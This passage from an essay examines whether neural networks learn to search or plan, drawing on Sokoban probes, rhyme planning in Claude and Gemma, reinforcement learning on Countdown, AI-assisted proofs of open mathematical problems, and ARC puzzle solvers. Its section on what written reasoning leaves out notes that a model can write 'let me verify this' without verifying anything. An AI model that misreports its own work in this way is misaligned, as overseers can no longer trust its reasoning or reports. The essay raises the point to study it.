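The network also tends to walk in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan improves about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers made it wait for six moves at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they retrained it with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than walking, it stood still in place of many of the circling steps. Training therefore seems to have taught the network to delay when its plan is not ready. This supports the middle version, because the network does much of the useful computation after it sees the level and gives up some reward to do so.

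### How the network builds its plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations for single squares and drew the results as arrows on the board, which let them watch plans form. Chains of arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they met. Sometimes a chain ran into an obstacle, and the network replaced it with a longer route.

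To test whether the plans affected the network's behavior, researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations to indicate that the network would never use the short route. When they altered the plan for the player's path, the network took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When they altered the plan for a box's path, it did so in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size had this effect in at most 34% of cases.

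Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. The network stores its plan in grids of numbers called path channels, each mostly tied to one direction. A high number on some square of a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Small sets of weights, called kernels, act on every square in the same way and build the plan:

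1. **Start.** Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the player by putting positive numbers on nearby squares.
2. **Extend.** Plan-extension kernels copy a positive number to the next square in the same direction, working forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker kernels copy it into the channel for another direction, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight.
3. **Stop.** Walls and targets contribute negative numbers, which keep a path from running through them.
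4. **Prune.** At a dead end, the extension kernels carry the negative number back along the path. This erases the last few steps and lets another route develop.
5. **Choose.** If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.
6. **Act.** Other channels read the plan at the player's square and pass the next move to the output.

Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network first represents both routes with similar activations. One is slightly stronger, and its lead grows until the other route vanishes a step or two later. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

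The network depends heavily on its 59 path channels. Erasing what they had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The researchers also found the main parts of the algorithm in four more networks they trained separately.

### Whether it compares alternatives

The extension kernels are part of a world model, since they encode where a push moves a box. The network also represents competing routes and drops the ones that are blocked. It is less clear whether the network evaluates these routes. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored estimate of how good each plan was and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and picking the best.

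In their 2025 account, the researchers come closer to calling it a search. They compare the numbers in the path channels to a value function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the higher number wins. But the numbers do not measure a route's length, although every step reduces the reward. A short route usually wins because it connects a box to a target sooner and can then suppress the longer one. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two paths. If two routes are equally good, a fixed bias in the weights determines which one the network takes.

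So the network evaluates a route by whether it is blocked and how quickly it connects. This evaluation is crude, but the ten-line maze program does no more, since it never scores a complete route either. If that program counts as searching, the Sokoban network does too. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the network as an example of the learned optimisers that *Risks from Learned Optimization* predicted.

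A recent experiment suggests that such an algorithm is easy to miss. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. On average, the agents recovered 76% of 11 findings. They did best with probes and worse with interventions, and they did not discover that the plans grow from both ends. The original paper may have been in the training data of the language models behind the agents, so the result is weak independent confirmation. But if capable researchers who know to look for planning can miss the method of search, failing to find search in a much larger network is weak evidence that it doesn't search.

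### Planning for a later word

Language models write one piece of text at a time, and a rhyme is a simple way to test whether they prepare for a later word. In March 2025, Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its model Claude does this many words ahead. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations already contained patterns, called features, that researchers could link to the words "rabbit" and "habit". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

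The model therefore had two candidate endings and wrote a line that led to one of them. But the experiment does not show that it predicted the line each word would produce and picked the better one. The model could have recalled both words as rhymes for "grab it" and used the one that was more strongly activated.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of result into a general test. A feature counts as planning for a later word only if it promotes that word and if suppressing it early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and makes the later word disappear. They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Given almost the same first line, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," and no feature passed. The model seems to have selected "habit" only at the end of the line,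 by combining features for the word's sound with features for compulsion, which "had to grab" had activated.

On programming problems, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one word to the next. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Gemma wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was about to add an instruction containing the number 1, the index of the second element. Suppressing the feature for "1" made it close the bracket instead, and the program failed.

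Another example is less convincing. Gemma was about to use the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and the test classified one feature as part of a plan to write the "2". That feature was already active in the first layer, on the word "find" in the task description. The model had done almost no processing by then, so the feature may have affected the program for some other reason. The test can also miss plans that don't depend on a particular word, such as a plan to end a story sadly.

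Gemma may have improvised its rhyme because it is small. Hanna and Ameisen concluded in 2026 that this sort of planning emerges as models get larger. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and current models are far more capable than either Haiku or Gemma, so the results are little evidence of how far ahead a language model can plan today.

### Heuristics instead of an algorithm

Some networks have not learned search or any other tidy algorithm for a task, even though one exists. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models do arithmetic with many small heuristics. For example, they classify one neuron, which mainly promotes the answers 5, 05 and 005, as a detector of results between 4 and 6.

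Arithmetic doesn't involve choosing between actions, so this is not a direct counterexample to the claim that search is needed. But like models' mistakes on long sums, it weakens the argument that training favours compact solutions.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested search more directly by training small transformers on networks of points joined by one-way links. Given a start and a goal, the transformer had to name the next point on a route between them. The researchers could generate unlimited examples, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

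The result depended on the training examples. In randomly generated networks, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a transformer trained on these did badly when it had to look further. The researchers then designed examples in which shortcuts were useless and long routes were as common as short ones. A six-layer transformer trained on these was almost perfect. When they limited its training to problems that required looking at most 12 steps ahead, it could also solve problems that required 13 or 14, but no more.

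The successful transformers store, for each point, a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer records that 5 is reachable from 1. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem allows this kind of doubling in a single forward pass. The result resembles the rat's learned map of the maze, except that the transformer builds a new map for every problem. A blocked passage would therefore cause no problem, because the new map would leave out that link.

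Larger networks of points were harder to learn, and making the transformer bigger did not help. Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier, but the transformer still struggled as the problems grew. Saparov and colleagues concluded that more scale and ordinary training will not produce robust search. This is a reasonable conclusion about what such training teaches a model to do in a forward pass, though large models that reason in writing have since solved far harder problems. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) studied transformers that learn the links one at a time during training instead of reading them with the question. It found that success depends on the kind of network the links form.

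These experiments conditionally support the idea that hard tasks produce search. A network may learn to search when no easier method works, but most training data contain many shortcuts.

### How far these searches reach

The Sokoban algorithm works somewhat on levels larger than those it was trained on. The network trained on ten-by-ten boards, and its output stage accepts no other size. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger than its training boards. In long zigzag corridors, it succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 onward, however much time it had before moving. The researchers later made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level, so part of the difficulty was that the plan faded over long distances.

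Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network changing its plan when walls appear or disappear during a level. A learned map of the maze failed this kind of test, so these examples are good evidence that the network plans while it plays. But the rules of the game stayed the same, and the network was trained on hundreds of thousands of levels.

The network's design probably helped too. Its memory has the same layout as the board, so a kernel that extends a path on one square works on all of them. When Guez and colleagues trained a comparable network with an ordinary flat memory, it solved 74% of levels instead of 99%. A simple network with flat memory also did no better when it waited. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a network without this advantage can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

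None of these networks contains the general search that the strong version requires. The Sokoban network accepts targets anywhere on the board, but the goal of pushing boxes onto targets is built into its weights, and no input could give it a different goal, such as blocking a doorway with a box. Leela looks ahead only to win at chess, and Saparov's transformers only find routes. Claude is more flexible because it can plan for many different rhymes, but choosing the last word of a line is very different from working out the consequences of an action in the world.

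## Written reasoning and the solution of open mathematical problems

A language model can spread its planning over many forward passes by searching in writing. It writes down a possible step, works out where the step leads, and goes back to try another if that one fails.

### Searching in writing

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do this in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. With four numbers, the player chooses from six pairs and four operations, which gives 24 possible first steps, followed by 12 possible second steps and 4 possible third steps, or 1,152 sequences in total.

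One problem is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A clean solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. One of the paper's example searches takes 31 operations:

1. It tries five first steps and writes down what each one leaves. For example, 74 − 44 = 30 leaves 24, 36 and 30.
2. It goes back to those three numbers and tries five second steps. The first, 36 − 24 = 12, leaves 30 and 12.
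3. It returns to the other four first steps and tries five second steps after each.
4. It comes back to 30 and 12, subtracts, gets 18, and writes that it has reached the goal.

After the sixth operation, the search was one subtraction away from the answer. It wrote out 24 more operations before trying that subtraction because it explored every branch to the same depth before going deeper. Its text contains proposed actions, their predicted results and a comparison with the target, so this is a search over consequences, although it predicts only how a few numbers change.

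The researchers wrote 12 simple search programs and used them to produce 500,000 records of this kind, of which only 57% ended in a solution. They trained one small transformer on these records and another on clean solutions to all 500,000 problems. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%. The clean solutions included more correct answers but no examples of recovering from a bad first step.

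The searching model did slightly worse than the average of the programs that produced its training data. It had to predict the result of each operation, which the programs got from a calculator, and it made about two arithmetic mistakes per search. After further training that rewarded correct answers, it solved about 36% of 10,000 problems that the programs had failed to solve when they produced the data. It also solved about 4% of another 10,000 that none of the 12 programs could solve, so it can't have copied those solutions from a program.

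### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers of large reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the text of its successful attempts more likely. How much the model gains depends on what it already tends to write.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training in the number game Countdown. Both were weak at the start, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%. Before the training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from failed steps more often than Llama did.

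The researchers tested whether these habits made the difference by first training Llama on examples that contained them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct answers. When they used meaningless filler of the same length instead, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%, so the benefit didn't come from simply writing more.

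This is good causal evidence that written search helps in Countdown. But Countdown is a game of trying combinations, so we would expect checking and backtracking to help there. The experiment provides less evidence about problems where the hard part is having the right idea.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does. They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

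If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. With 256 attempts at a given problem, its chance of solving it at least once is 99.4%. If training raises the success rate to 60% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two, the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 48%, but the share of problems the model can ever solve falls from 100% to 80%.

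Yue and colleagues read the original model's answers to 25 school-level problems that it solved only rarely. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, so the model wasn't just guessing. They concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model find its existing solutions in fewer attempts but does not give it new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

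The dispute continued in 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. Yue and colleagues had not ruled this out, since they criticised the methods of the time and called for more training and better exploration.

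The distinction between finding a solution faster and gaining a new one also becomes less useful as solutions get longer. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes. It would succeed about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. If training raised its accuracy to 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 37% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' definition, the proof was within the original model's reach in principle, but nobody could have run enough attempts to obtain it.

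Who is right matters less for the claim about search. Training of this kind is an amortised search, because it tries many attempts and makes the successful ones more likely, and that is enough for the weak version. But training can also strengthen habits such as checking and backtracking, and a model that has learned them searches again on every new problem. That would fit the middle version even if training added no new solutions.

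### Three results on open problems

New Countdown problems are still very similar to the ones in training. An open mathematical problem is a stricter test of whether a model can solve unfamiliar tasks, because nobody has published a solution that the model could have memorised.

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1970s. The conjecture is that if a network of points and links stays connected no matter which single link is removed, it has a collection of loops that together pass along each link exactly twice. In a triangular pyramid, for example, the outlines of the four faces form such a collection, because each edge borders two faces.

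The Decoder reports that the model took just under an hour and used 64 subagents (separate runs of a model that work on parts of a job). In *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*, OpenAI defines the terms and instructs the model to resolve the conjecture completely. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the instructions also included not giving up.

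As Geelen (2026) explains in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, the proof starts from a theorem by François Jaeger. Jaeger showed how to give every link a label of three binary digits, not all zero, so that the labels at each point add up to an even number in every digit. The new proof uses linear algebra to turn these labels into pairs of colours, with each colour appearing an even number of times at every point. The links of each colour then split into loops, and because every link has two colours, the loops cover each link twice.

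In the same week, *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers. Part I* (2026) gave a different proof, starting from a theorem by Paul Seymour. This time a person had written a four-stage strategy and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to apply it to open problems related to the conjecture. Two proofs based on known theorems appeared within a week, so the conjecture was probably close to existing knowledge, although specialists had missed both routes for decades.

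In August 2026, Anthropic gave a fuller account of work by an unreleased version of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the zeros of the zeta function that determine how the prime numbers are distributed all lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. According to Anthropic, Claude raised this minimum to 67.2% while trying to prove the whole hypothesis.

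Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, and reviewed one another's work. After finding the new bound, subagents looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had published it before.

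Claude produced 31 million tokens, or short pieces of text, over the two sessions. Writing them took about 31 million forward passes, because a model writes one token at a time. Sumner's part was mostly limited to messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Like the cycle double cover proof, this proof is a new combination of known results, in this case recent work by several mathematicians and a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

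Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, which covers 6 October to 16 November. This time Alpöge contributed much more than encouragement. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the matching setting for the real problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

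The original proof fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check, including one by a second, independently written checker. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A finished proof's length is therefore a poor measure of how much searching it took, and the proof also leaves out the ideas that failed.

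The August result is the clearest support here for the middle version. The same model failed with its first 650 ideas, then made progress when it worked longer and in more depth, with very little human checking along the way. Its work on the problem changed between the sessions, while its training stayed the same. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, because Claude also organised the second session differently and could build on what it had learned from the first.

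Recognition may still have supplied the decisive idea. A model that has learned from a large part of the mathematical literature might connect two papers in a single forward pass, much as a grandmaster notices a move, and use the remaining 31 million tokens to pursue failed ideas and check the one that works. The large number of agents doesn't rule this out. If each of 64 independent agents had a 5% chance of having the right idea, at least one of them would have it 96% of the time. Running many agents this way is still a search, but a crude one that only requires recognising success.

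Companies also have more reason to publish successes than failures, so results like these show that AI systems can solve some very hard open problems, but not how often they succeed on problems in general.

### Whether proving a theorem means predicting consequences

The agents searched over strategies, intermediate statements and calculations, not actions in the world. The results are therefore much better evidence that solving a problem requires search than that the search must be over consequences.

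A defender of the stronger claim can reply that choosing an approach, like choosing which lemma to try next, involves predicting an outcome. A coordinator with 60 subagents and limited time has to decide which ideas deserve a day's work, and a sensible decision depends on what that work is likely to produce.

This reply is right about how a good mathematician works, but a mathematical search needs much less prediction than a rescue does. Writing down a step in a proof is the same as taking it, and a failed step wastes only time, so a model can try an idea and see what happens instead of forecasting the result. The fire commander on the overpass could not try the harness on the woman and undo the attempt if it hurt her. Claude's 650 failed ideas look more like trial and error than accurate foresight.

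Claude's forecast about the project as a whole was also wrong. Anthropic says that Claude was initially sceptical that it could make meaningful progress, and that the encouragement seems to have helped it get past this. If Claude had relied only on its own forecast, it might have stopped, but a person who couldn't judge the mathematics kept the search going.

These systems come closer to the strong version than the chess and Sokoban networks did, because people can give them goals in ordinary text. Someone can ask the same system for a proof about loops in a network or about the zeros of a function. This evidence bears on Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments for search. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky reacted to the Riemann proof by predicting that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test".

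The condition in that prediction is important. In mathematics, a checker can confirm that the search has succeeded, so a model can try hundreds of bad ideas before finding one that works. There is no such checker for a plan to rescue a failing company, and the manager may learn that the plan was bad only after carrying it out. A search that accepts any goal with a reliable test would be extremely powerful, but less general than one that accepts any goal.

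### What the written record leaves out

A model's written reasoning need not show all the computation that produced its answer, so reading it may not reveal whether the model searched. In the Countdown records, the 2024 team wrote out the moves, the backtracking and the comparisons with the target. They left out the estimates of which numbers looked promising and the reasons for dropping a branch because they wanted the model to develop its own. A reader can therefore see that the search moved to another branch but not why.

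A model can also stop writing down part of its search. Early in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Gandhi and colleagues found that it later tried one combination after another until it reached the right answer, without writing any evaluation. It must still have compared the results with the target in some way, since it stopped when it had the answer. Someone who counted only the written comments would wrongly conclude that it had stopped checking.

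The opposite mistake is possible too, because a model can write "let me verify this" without verifying anything. The experiment with meaningless filler is some evidence that this didn't happen in Countdown, since the content of the text made a large difference. It doesn't show how closely a large model's text follows its computation on a research problem.

The published record of the zeta result also lacks the agent's private reasoning. Anthropic released an annotated transcript of one agent's work, with notes that Claude wrote afterwards, but for the private reasoning it gives only the length of each silent interval. Readers can follow the agent's commands, its messages and the files in which it kept notes and draft proofs, but they can't see how it decided what to try next. The missing reasoning would be the best place to check whether the agent compared approaches by predicting their results.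 Even that might not settle the matter, since the agent could choose between two ideas within a forward pass, just as Leela's chess network looks ahead within one.

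## Grid puzzles solved by program search and by training on the test problem

In 2019 François Chollet published a collection of grid puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to measure how well a system learns tasks it could not have prepared for. Chollet thought skill at a single game was a poor measure of intelligence, since enough practice can produce it. Programs had already beaten the best human Go players, for example, but only after millions of practice games. Each ARC puzzle therefore follows its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples.

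*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a yearly competition to solve the puzzles, describes their format. The solver sees at least two pairs of grids, typically three, and each pair shows a grid before and after the puzzle's hidden rule changes it. The solver then has two attempts to produce the exact result of applying the rule to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Solving the puzzles requires no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children usually have before the age of four, such as objects and simple counting.

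### Thirty programs for one puzzle

Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind. Each digit stands for a colour, and a slash starts a new row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 100 / 100 / 100 | 002 / 002 / 002 |
| Second example | 100 / 100 / 110 | 002 / 002 / 022 |
| Test | 010 / 110 / 000 | ? |

The simplest method is to list programs in a small language and run each one on the examples. Suppose the language has five operations: mirror the grid left to right, mirror it top to bottom, rotate it 90 degrees clockwise, rotate it 180 degrees, and change every 1 to a 2. There are five programs with one step and 25 with two. Four of these 30 reproduce the first output. They combine the change from 1 to 2 with the left-to-right mirror or the 180-degree rotation, in either order.

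In the second example, a half turn would put the foot of the L at the top, so those two programs fail. The remaining two are the same rule written in different orders, and both turn the test grid into 020 / 022 / 000. If the puzzle had included only the first example, the half turn would have fit it just as well and given the wrong answer on the test grid.

Such lists grow quickly. With 50 operations, there are more than 300 million five-step programs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a language built for generating practice puzzles, in which a program picks one object, changes its shape and draws the result. There are 129,600 such programs, and allowing one or two more changes to the shape gives 88.4 million. When Nguyen and Trinh ran 89,600 candidates on a fixed set of inputs, about 39% behaved just like another candidate, apart from rotations and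 reflections.

ARC Prize, which runs the competition, does not think this kind of brute-force search demonstrates intelligence, and it limits computing time. A good solver has to find the right rule after testing only a tiny share of the possible rules.

### Programs written by a language model

A language model can skip most of the bad candidates. In 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, describes the procedure:

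1. The model reads the examples and writes a program for the rule.
2. Ordinary software runs the program on the example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
3. The model tries to repair programs that fail.
4. Programs that reproduce every example run on the test grid and supply the answer.

This program search solved about 50% of ARC-AGI-1. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* reports that it scored 43% on a separate leaderboard. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, up to a limit, so going from 1,000 programs to 10,000 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

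The software engineer Jeremy Berman built on this method with an evolutionary search, which uses the test results of one batch of programs to write a better batch. It scored 53.6% in December 2024. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes how Berman later replaced the Python with instructions in plain English and reached 79.6%, at $8.42 per puzzle. A similar search by E. Pang stays with Python but saves useful pieces of code from earlier searches to reuse on later puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) gives its score as 77.1%, at an estimated $2.56 per puzzle.

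Two weeks after Berman's first result, a preview of o3, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length in writing, scored 75.7% at about $200 per puzzle. It scored 87.5% with roughly 172 times as much computation, a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase in computation.

ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. According to Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, its designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each new one. Combining rules makes the search much longer, since 1,000 candidate rules can form a million ordered pairs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the next test in the series, says people take about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first set and 300 seconds for one from the second. At least two members of the public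 solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle without training, while Berman's English-language search solved only 29.4% of the puzzles.

### Training on the test puzzle

The other main approach, test-time training, changes the network instead of writing programs. The network learns from the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. Each example comes with its answer, so the system can hold one back and train the network to predict that answer from the other examples. The small puzzle above has two examples, so it would provide two exercises. The system then makes altered copies of each exercise by turning or mirroring all its grids together and swapping colours. With eight orientations and ten ways of swapping colours, the two exercises become 160. A quarter turn changes the rule "mirror left to right" to "mirror top to bottom", but all the examples in an exercise still follow the same rule.

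Ekin Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on exercises like these improves accuracy on ARC, and the best teams in the 2024 and 2025 competitions relied on it. In *arc tiny transformer models*, a network with 50 million parameters solved 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after ordinary training. With test-time training and 128 altered versions of each test problem, it solved 47.75%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of test-time training alone, because the second system also chose from many more candidate answers and could submit two of them.

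Most of these systems also search. The ARChitects, who won in 2024, explored possible answer grids with a depth-first search, which follows one line of possibilities as far as it can before backing up. The search dropped any partial answer whose probability fell below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 10% and the network gives the first cell a 20% chance of being blue. If the most likely color for the next cell then has a 40% chance, the partial answer has a probability of 8% and the search drops it. To choose among the surviving answers, the system compared how probable each one was when the whole puzzle was rotated or reflected. The system searches over answers and never has to state the puzzle's rule.

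CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, does no such search. For each puzzle, a network with 76,000 parameters starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. The training aims for the most compact description of the puzzle and uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Each step has only one candidate. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

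Whether CompressARC's training on the puzzle counts as search depends on the definition. Someone who defends the weak version by counting training as search should count this too, and because the training begins only after the puzzle arrives, it would also satisfy the middle version. If search requires comparing separate candidates, CompressARC is a counterexample to the middle version, though a modest one, since it fails most of the easier puzzles and solves only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. But this stricter definition also excludes ordinary training by gradient descent, so the weak version can no longer be defended in the easiest way, by counting training as search.

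### Refinement loops

Chollet and colleagues call both approaches "refinement loops", which use feedback to repeatedly make a program or network slightly better. The loop may improve Python code, English instructions, a network's weights or a draft answer.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network from 2025, shows how easily people can credit the wrong part of a system. It is named for its two connected modules, one slow and one fast, but ARC Prize found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well. Most of the gain came from refining the answer repeatedly and from training on altered copies of the puzzles. A later design, the Tiny Recursive Model, has one network of 7 million parameters that improves its draft answer up to 16 times. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

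Developers can also add a refinement loop to a large language model without changing the model's weights. Imbue (2026) used the same evolutionary search and prompts with several models, and the company Poetiq built a different loop around Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize also tested Qwen3.8-27B at two settings for how much it reasons before answering. The scores are for ARC-AGI-2:

| Model | What changed | Before | After |
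|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | evolutionary search | 12.1% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | evolutionary search | 34.0% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq's refinement loop | 31% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | low to extra-high reasoning effort | 22.8% | 42.4% |

Since the weights didn't change, the improvement came from more or better computation on the puzzle itself. This is some of the clearest evidence for the middle version, at least for puzzles that the model can't already solve with little effort. But Poetiq's loop raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

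Even with the search, Kimi only matched Gemini 3 Flash's score without it. A search can test only the candidates that the model proposes, and Gemini 3 Flash probably proposed better ones. KataGo had a similar problem with rings of stones, where searching ten million positions was often not enough to make up for a misleading network.

Long reasoning isn't always necessary either. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while a version of Gemini 3 that thinks for longer used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle. When a model finds the rule almost at once, the puzzle is like the familiar fires for which an officer considers only one option.

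### Scores in 2026

Frontier models have since solved nearly all the puzzles in both sets. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Competition entries have much tighter limits. They run offline on four modest graphics processors, with twelve hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes each. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, scored 24.03% using test-time training and many artificial practice puzzles. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and credits the year's progress in general terms to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time. It doesn't explain how Chen's system works, so the system's score is not yet evidence for or against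 search.

Nguyen and Trinh also describe their own, lower-scoring entry. Their version of Qwen3.8-27B improved its score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because they changed how it used its time. They started one long attempt at every puzzle before any second attempts, and after each answer they had the model write a Python program and check that program on the examples. Their best score, 56.67%, came from a larger model with a tool for checking programs.

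At the other extreme, AlexNot, by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, contains no neural network. It evolves programs, guided by explicitly coded pattern-matchers for basic ideas about objects and space. It favours programs that compress the examples, meaning short programs that leave few errors. In the small puzzle above, a program that just stored the two output grids would also fit both examples, but it would be longer than "mirror and change colour" and useless on the test grid.

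AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of processor time each. Case and Danger estimate the cost at $0.000035 per puzzle. The score is about as good as third place in the 2025 competition, although the competition used hidden puzzles and AlexNot's developers could look at the public ones.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's network and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They take this to suggest that the two kinds of system work better combined than alone. But Nguyen and Trinh measured an average of 28.96% for the released NVARC network alone, and found that repeated runs of the same setup typically differ from their average by about two points, so AlexNot's contribution could be quite small.

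AlexNot is still useful evidence because little of its success can come from stored experience. It was never trained on millions of puzzles or on internet text, so it has to find the rule by searching. But its developers knew what kind of puzzle to expect and chose its pattern-matchers accordingly. Chollet distinguishes what is new to a system from what is new to its developer, which implies that some of the credit for AlexNot's generalisation belongs to its developers.

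### Whether the puzzles are still new

Another possible explanation for the high scores is that language models now know this kind of puzzle well. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI reasoning works where a model's training covers the subject and the task provides a way to check answers. They think models can "overfit" even to a secret test if its puzzles are too similar to published ones.

Chollet and colleagues' main evidence comes from testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the puzzles as grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Yet the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. It must have learned a good deal about ARC puzzles in training. They can't tell whether developers intended this, or how much it raised the scores.

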